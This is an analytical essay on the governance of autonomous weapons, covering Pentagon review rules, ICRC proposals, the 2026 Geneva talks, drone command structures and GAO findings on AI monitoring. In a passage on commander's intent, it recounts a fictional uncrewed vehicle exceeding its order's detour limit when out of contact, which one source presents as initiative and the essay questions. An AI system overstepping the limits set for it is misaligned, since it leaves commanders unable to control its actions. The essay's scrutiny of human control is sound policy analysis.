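Most autonomous weapons must pass a review by three senior officials before development and another before fielding. In the first, the officials check that the weapon meets the time and area rule and that its design and planned use account for the risk to non-targets. In the second, they also check that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. A substantial change to the software, targets, setting or expected countermeasures can require a new review. If officials had approved LOCAAS for the desert, they would probably have had to review it again before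 commanders used it near towns.

The review has gaps. The directive does not apply to mines, so CAPTOR would need no approval under it despite choosing its own targets. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

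Outsiders also cannot see how strict the officials are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. LOCAAS is evidence that American leaders have turned down a weapon of this kind, but its main tests came before the directive existed, so it does not show how the formal review works.

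Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities, but the 2023 text does not require this.

### The update ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, the memorandum that President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The update must take account of rapid advances in AI, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and follow the memorandum's general policy. The memorandum does not mention the time and area rule or the senior reviews, so it neither protects nor abolishes them.

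The general policy directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and officials could decide that a second senior review is one of them. But it also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, this definition would rule out an AI version of LOCAAS that lacked a data link. The Pentagon could avoid this reading by treating limits set before launch as sufficient control.

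The 90 days ended on 3 September. There has been no public report of a reissued directive, but that is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that 90 days was long enough to work out how the changes might endanger American troops. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an accident could lead an allied country to restrict American bases or overflights, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

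Others want the directive to cover more than weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The LOCAAS calculation partly supports this idea. Software that looks for targets in a whole country's records has a far larger search area than any flying weapon, and a small share of false matches can put many wrong names on a list. With such software, though, people can still check the list before anyone attacks.

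### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published its proposals for binding rules in May 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people directly. It would allow others under a combination of limits:

- **Target:** only certain types, such as objects that are military by their nature.
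- **Duration, area and scale:** narrow enough for a person to exercise judgment about a specific attack.
- **Situation:** for example, only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision:** people must be able to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

Most of these limits correspond to a term in the formula for wrong matches. A narrow target class makes mistakes rarer, a smaller area brings the weapon into contact with fewer objects, and an empty setting removes most of the non-targets. Limiting the duration keeps the commander's knowledge from going out of date. The ICRC doesn't propose a maximum number of minutes or square miles, so states would still have to argue about how strict the limits should be.

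CAPTOR easily meets the limits on targets and situations, but it waits for months, which would be hard to reconcile with a judgment about a specific attack. LOCAAS would meet the limit on targets if its library contained only missile launchers, but it would fail the limit on situations wherever there was traffic. Neither weapon could meet a strict requirement for supervision. Work and the ICRC agree on many of the limits a weapon should have. They disagree about whether those limits can replace a person who can stop it, and the ICRC wants the rules to be legally binding.

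### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations.

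The conference ended on 21 November without doing so. It gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews reports that the group may recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

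Supporters of a treaty argue that machines should not kill without human control and accountability, and that states must act before the weapons are too common to regulate. Activists cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say that armed drones able to strike independently are already used in a few conflicts, though not widely. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

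Activists blamed the United States and Russia for weakening the text. Advocacy groups said both countries wanted more freedom to develop such weapons, though these groups are their opponents on the issue. American officials have long argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. Work adds that better target recognition could reduce civilian deaths and friendly fire, so rules based on today's weapons might block safer ones. But a treaty could limit area, duration and target class without banning better sensors, and Work himself says American weapons have operated within such limits for decades.

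Enforcement is harder, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot tell by looking at a drone such as the Altius whether a person must approve each target. Limits on search area and time would be just as hard to verify from outside. Supporters can reply that states also accept laws of war, such as the duty to take precautions before an attack, even though nobody can verify compliance in advance, because those laws give investigators and courts a standard to apply afterwards.

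The convention works by consensus, so any one of the opponents can block a decision. The 163 states could negotiate elsewhere, as many governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia, which activists blame for the outcome in Geneva, joined neither treaty. A new treaty made that way could contain stricter limits, but it would probably not bind those two countries.

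## Testing which arrangements carry over to autonomous systems

Without a binding treaty, each armed force will decide how to use autonomous weapons, and most will argue from precedent. Supporters can cite homing torpedoes and shipboard guns that have worked well for decades, while critics can cite the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly jets in 2003. But neither record is much use for judging a new weapon until someone works out why the old one succeeded or failed.

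The way to test a precedent is to identify what made the old arrangement work and then check whether the same is true of the new system. The CAPTOR mine seemed safe mainly because there were no civilian objects in the deep water it monitored. A drone that searches a town for tanks operates among civilian objects, so CAPTOR is a poor argument for it, even if the drone has much better sensors.

The same steps show how copying an old safeguard can fail. A designer might imitate the two-person rule for nuclear weapons by requiring two programs to agree before a weapon fires. But that rule relies on two officers seldom making the same mistake, and two copies of one program reading the same sensor will always make the same mistakes.

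### Five conditions

The arrangements air forces devised relied on five conditions, each of which can be met to varying degrees. No military doctrine lists them in this form.

Most arrangements had a person near the end of the chain who could interpret an order or refuse it. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov declined to report an apparent American attack. But human judgment is an unreliable safeguard. In 1994, F-15 pilots over Iraq misidentified two friendly helicopters by sight and shot them down.

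Commanders also needed working communications to redirect a force or call it back. Some arrangements were designed to handle a loss of communications. For example, Strategic Air Command told its bombers to turn for home unless they received an order to attack.

Targets had to be easy to tell apart from everything else nearby. This depends on the place as much as on the sensor, so a weapon that meets the condition over open sea can fail it near a port.

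Predictable behaviour matters because commanders can set sensible limits on a system only if they know what it will do within them. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not know how broadly their system defined an enemy missile.

Finally, someone had to be answerable for the decision, with enough information and authority to have decided otherwise. A lieutenant with ten seconds to overrule a computer hardly meets that condition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) calls a soldier in that position a "cooked apple", who takes the blame for a decision that the surrounding system had already taken away, as opposed to a "bad apple", who knowingly breaks the rules.

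Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. The CAPTOR mine had no way to get human permission before attacking, but there was little else around it that could be mistaken for a submarine. Answerability works differently. It cannot stop a weapon in flight, but it gives someone a reason to check the order before launch.

### Eight arrangements

| Arrangement | What made it work | Does that hold for an autonomous system? | Verdict |
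|---|---|---|---|
| Shared picture | People questioned doubtful tracks before passing them on | Machines can follow more tracks, but one wrong label can reach every aircraft at once | Carries over with changes: show the age and source of each track |
| Delegated execution | Crews knew the purpose of an order and could adapt or refuse it | Nobody has shown that a machine understands a purpose well enough | Doubtful |
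| Tasking orders | Exact targets, times, routes and codes reached crews before take-off | Yes, because machines can follow exact instructions without a link | Carries over |
| Identification rules | Two independent sources gave positive evidence of an enemy | Only if the sensors and software fail for different reasons | Carries over with changes: test for shared errors |
| Strike approval | Staff studied a particular place before a commander approved the attack | Only for targets that people choose before launch | Carries over with changes: approve the worst attack the limits allow |
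| Release locks | A weapon could not arm without a code from a higher authority | Yes, if the lock is separate from the software that picks targets | Carries over |
| Supervised automatic fire | Crews watched one system, with distinctive targets and few friends nearby | Rarely, if one person watches many machines over crowded ground | Doubtful beyond close-in defence |
| Bounded search | Small areas and short searches held few things to mistake for a target | Only in similar places, since limits that suit a desert may fail near a town | Carries over with changes: set new limits for each place |

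Tasking orders and release locks carry over because neither requires the machine to use judgment. As before, though, an aircraft that has lost its link cannot receive the code to unlock its weapon, so commanders must either unlock the weapon before take-off or accept that it may come back unused.

Strike approval needs more than a small adjustment for weapons that search for their own targets. When people have chosen a building in advance, staff can estimate the harm in the usual way, whether or not the aircraft has a pilot. When the weapon will find its own target, they have no chosen building to study. A cautious headquarters would assume that the weapon will attack at the most crowded spot its limits allow. If ten people might be within the blast there, the decision on whether to approve the whole search should go to an officer with authority to accept ten casualties, even if most of the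 area is empty.

### Can a machine follow a commander's intent?

Experts disagree most about delegated execution. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that armed forces should treat a machine much as mission command treats a junior officer. The commander states a purpose and sets limits, and the machine works out the method. They argue that close human control needs a steady communications link, which an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that makes autonomous systems attractive. They think people remain responsible because deploying a machine always takes a chain of human decisions.

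Devitt's essay, which has the same main title, proposes a more cautious plan. Her "advance control directive" is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before a mission, a commander, lawyers, engineers and other specialists would work through simulations of it, slowing down a missile defence or speeding up a months-long undersea patrol so that people could follow and judge each decision. The commander would then sign a directive stating what the machine may do.

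Devitt applies this plan to van Creveld's eight functions of command, which run from collecting information to monitoring the result. People rehearse all eight in advance. During the mission, the machine collects current information, compares it with the situations in the directive and carries out the choice people have already made. It cannot revise the agreement or depart from the authorised actions.

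Hepworth and colleagues describe a machine that can depart from its orders. In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. When its message fails to get through, the vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative expected of a good human subordinate.

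Accepting two extra percentage points of delay is reasonable when it helps an ambulance save a life. A weapon with the same freedom could leave its search area to reach a target just outside it if nobody answered its call. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its commander's limits to break off or seek operator input. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) see this rule as a return to direct human control in a policy that otherwise relies mainly on careful design and testing.

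The main objection to both proposals is that mission command works because the subordinate understands why the commander gave the order. Suppose the order is to destroy a bridge so that enemy tanks cannot cross. When the aircraft arrives, the tanks are already across and the bridge is full of refugees. A pilot who knows the purpose can see that the attack no longer serves it, but a machine given only the target, the time and the permitted weapon may attack anyway, because all three still match the order.

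Hepworth and colleagues accept much of the difficulty, saying that machine understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" in research on shared understanding. But they are more optimistic than Robert Bunker, who in 2020 assessed how far the principles of mission command apply to armed robots. Bunker answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They and Bunker both answer "no" for mutual trust, because a machine cannot trust its commander.

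They support the higher ratings mainly with the ambulance story, in which they decided that the vehicle would interpret its orders correctly. The story illustrates what they want from such a machine but is not evidence that anyone can build one. A fairer test would give machines and junior officers the same orders, including some whose wording and purpose conflict, and compare their choices. People would fail some of these cases too, as J. E. B. Stuart's absence at Gettysburg suggests.

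Under Devitt's plan, the machine needs to understand less, but people need to foresee more. She concedes there is a good deal of evidence that advance care directives, the medical model for her plan, fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations beforehand cover what happens. She argues that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions that people can plan for. But war is harder to plan for than medical care in one respect, because the enemy will look for situations the directive does not cover.

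### Control before launch, and who exercises it

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that control lies in the whole targeting process. People set objectives, check targets, choose weapons and estimate harm long before anyone fires. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, but many people have helped to control the strike. In 2019, Australia described its arrangements to other governments in similar terms. Devitt sets out the stages of those arrangements, from design and legal review through testing and training to the rules for a particular mission.

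This argument explains why a person at the last step may add little. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, American diplomats said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises hardly any judgment. But the targeting process gave the wrong building to the crew at Belgrade in 1999 and to the missiles at Minab in 2026. Even when many people share control, someone must still be able to catch an error late in the process. Shared control also covers less when a weapon searches for its own target, because nobody can check a particular target until the weapon finds it.

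Hepworth and colleagues credit Ekelhof and another researcher with identifying four elements that definitions of meaningful human control share: informed and trained operators, a way to intervene in time, predictable and reliable systems, and accountability. These match most of the five conditions but leave out the condition that targets should be easy to tell apart, which depends partly on the location.

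Simonetti and Tripodi expect networks and automation to centralise decisions and perhaps to end mission command. A German panzer division could choose its own moves in France in 1940, but by 2003 every headquarters above the US 1st Marine Division could watch its advance in Iraq. They fear that leaders will treat an AI adviser as an oracle and bypass experienced staff. War might then look quick and free of risk, which could make leaders readier to strike first.

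Hepworth and colleagues instead predict that the growing volume of information will push militaries towards decentralisation. Neither side offers measurements, and both could be right about different parts of the decision. Five hundred autonomous aircraft might each choose their own route and moment to attack, yet all apply a rule that one office wrote. If that rule were bad, identical software would repeat the mistake wherever the same conditions arose, whereas some of 500 human crews would question a bad order or interpret it differently.

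### A search for radars without a radio link

The following example and its figures are invented. An uncrewed combat aircraft searches for enemy air defence radars ahead of a strike, and a pilot in a crewed fighter approves each attack over a data link. If jamming cuts the link, the order below applies. The aircraft would then count as an autonomous weapon, so it would normally need the Pentagon's senior review in advance.

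| Item | Order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A box 20 by 30 nautical miles east of a river, with weapons locked outside it | Friendly troops have radars west of the river |
| Time | 02:10 to 02:50 | Those troops may cross at 03:00 |
| Target class | Two types of enemy missile-guidance radar, only while transmitting | Few civilian objects send similar signals |
| Identification proof | The signal matches a stored pattern, and a camera picture matches the vehicle | A decoy has to pass both tests |
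| Harm limit | One small bomb per radar, and no attack within 150 metres of a building on the map approved at 20:00 | The blast should not reach anyone indoors |
| Abort rule | Return if time runs out, either sensor fails or the aircraft is unsure of its position by more than 100 metres | A fault could make the other limits meaningless |
| Responsible officer | The colonel who signs the order and can refuse to launch | One named person has to judge the limits as a whole |

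Devitt's suggested contents for a directive cover most of these items more generally. She adds records that investigators can examine afterwards and instructions for recovering a damaged machine.

The order could fail because the map is out of date. A relief agency might put up tents in an empty field at 22:00, four hours before the aircraft finds a radar 80 metres from them. The signal and the picture both match the target description, and the map shows no buildings, so the aircraft attacks as ordered. A pilot might have noticed the tents and held fire, although people watching by camera can also be wrong, as they were in Kabul in 2021.

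The colonel could add a rule against attacking if the camera detects any other vehicle, tent or person within 150 metres. That would probably save the people in the field. It would also let the enemy protect every radar by parking a car beside it, so the colonel has to decide how many missed radars the extra safety is worth.

The aircraft could also carry out an order after the reason for it has gone. Suppose jamming cuts the link at 02:12, and at 02:20 the two governments agree to a ceasefire starting at 02:30. Headquarters cannot notify the aircraft, which destroys a radar at 02:41. A pilot with a dead radio might well do the same, because the lost link causes the failure. In the attack beside the tents, by contrast, a person near the end of the chain might have prevented the strike.

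A shorter search would reduce this danger but find fewer radars. At 450 knots, with sensors that cover a strip ten nautical miles wide, the aircraft needs eight minutes to search the box once, ignoring turns. If each pass has a 30 per cent chance of catching a particular radar while it transmits, then

chance of finding it = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

where n is the number of passes. Suppose also that the chance of an event that would make headquarters cancel the attack is 2 per cent an hour.

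| Time without a link | Passes | Chance of finding the radar | Chance that headquarters wants to cancel but cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 5 | 83% | 1.3% |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 51% | 0.5% |
| None: return when the link fails | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the arrangement Strategic Air Command used, but here it lets an enemy end every search with a jammer. Even if the aircraft's software were the same, the colonel might accept 40 minutes in the middle of a long war but none while diplomats were negotiating.

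### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

No known American order resembles this one. The nearest programme is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to produce the first version, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*. That version is for air-to-air combat. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said in September that it was too early to decide what the second version should do, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes*. Attacking ground targets is one option.

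Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors that draws on Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a test on 15 July in which Anduril's prototype fired a live missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The company's software received the target data, and a human operator then authorised the shot. The Air Force says only a human operator will ever have authority to release weapons.

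If the Air Force keeps to that rule, a CCA that loses its link will have to hold fire. As long as communications work, the rule ensures that a person can refuse a strike and that someone is answerable for it. The July test showed that target data, approval and launch could work in sequence. The organisers had supplied the target, so the test did not cover telling enemies from friends, and the published account does not describe a lost link.

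The rule will be harder to follow as the number of aircraft grows. The Air Force wants at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032, more than it had recently planned (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). A fighter pilot who supervised four of them and needed 15 seconds to check each target would take a minute to answer four simultaneous requests. In that minute, two jets flying towards each other at 500 knots each would close by nearly 17 nautical miles. The pilot may start approving targets in groups, or ask for permission to approve them in advance.

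The software may also change separately from the aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, reports that the June awards covered production and "mission autonomy" software, which controls how the aircraft carries out its task. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, counts six software companies, while Aviation Week describes a continuing contest with three firms besides the two aircraft makers. With several suppliers, the Air Force can replace a poor program, but a pilot who has learned to predict one program may misjudge the next because the aircraft looks the same.

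### One command for drones

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for the Pentagon to send President Trump its choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to have an initial capability. Creating the command requires authority from Congress. If legislation does not come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

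The plan resembles the "penny packets" of air power that Arthur Tedder complained about, but his objection depended on aircraft being scarce and able to reach a whole theatre. A CCA comes close to meeting both conditions. Defense Daily puts its estimated price at $20 million before mission equipment, so commanders will probably never have as many as they want. Cheap short-range drones are neither scarce nor able to reach a whole theatre.

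The memo's mission statement is mostly about building and sustaining large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. Vincent reports that Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which suggests it would buy equipment and train people as the Army or Air Force does. The argument for giving that work to one headquarters is that it could set common standards. If every drone followed the same rules for identifying itself and for what to do when it lost its link, crews sharing the sky with drones from several services would know what to expect.

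It is less clear who would direct the drones in battle. If the new command did, crewed and uncrewed aircraft over the same target might answer to different generals, which would repeat the divided control of the air war over North Vietnam. Leaving the drones with the theatre's air commander and local ground units would avoid this. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). These components could help the command fit into existing forces, or they could add another headquarters that has to agree.

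Responsibility could also be divided. The new command might supply the standard limits for a search, while a colonel in the theatre signed the order. After a mistaken attack, the colonel could blame the limits, and the command could blame the colonel's decision to use them there. If the order named both the person who set each limit and the person who approved the mission, either would find it harder to escape blame.

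### Monitoring after deployment

Commanders will know whether a system still behaves predictably only if someone keeps checking it. In a report published on 14 October 2026, GAO examined how the Pentagon follows its own guidance on responsible AI. Of more than 300 projects under way, it asked officials about ten, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR, gives some of the answers. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and six had identified risks in operational use.

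An answer of "don't know" does not mean "no", and some projects were at an early stage. GAO did not choose the ten projects at random, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The principles come from a memo and are not binding, though most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

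A hypothetical target-recognition program shows why the missing answers matter. In tests, it mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a missile launcher. The enemy then changes the appearance of its launchers, engineers update the program, and the error rate rises to one in 200. Among 2,000 civilian lorries, the program would now make about ten mistakes instead of two. Staff who collected and checked the results would probably notice. But if each unit saw only 100 lorries and nobody combined their records, most units would see no mistakes.

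The Pentagon has few people to organise such work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible had filled only three of its ten posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete. The council that coordinates its organisations on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of those organisations told GAO that more cooperation could have eased problems they had during that time.

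The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a formal charter and act on the division's staffing, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganised. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".
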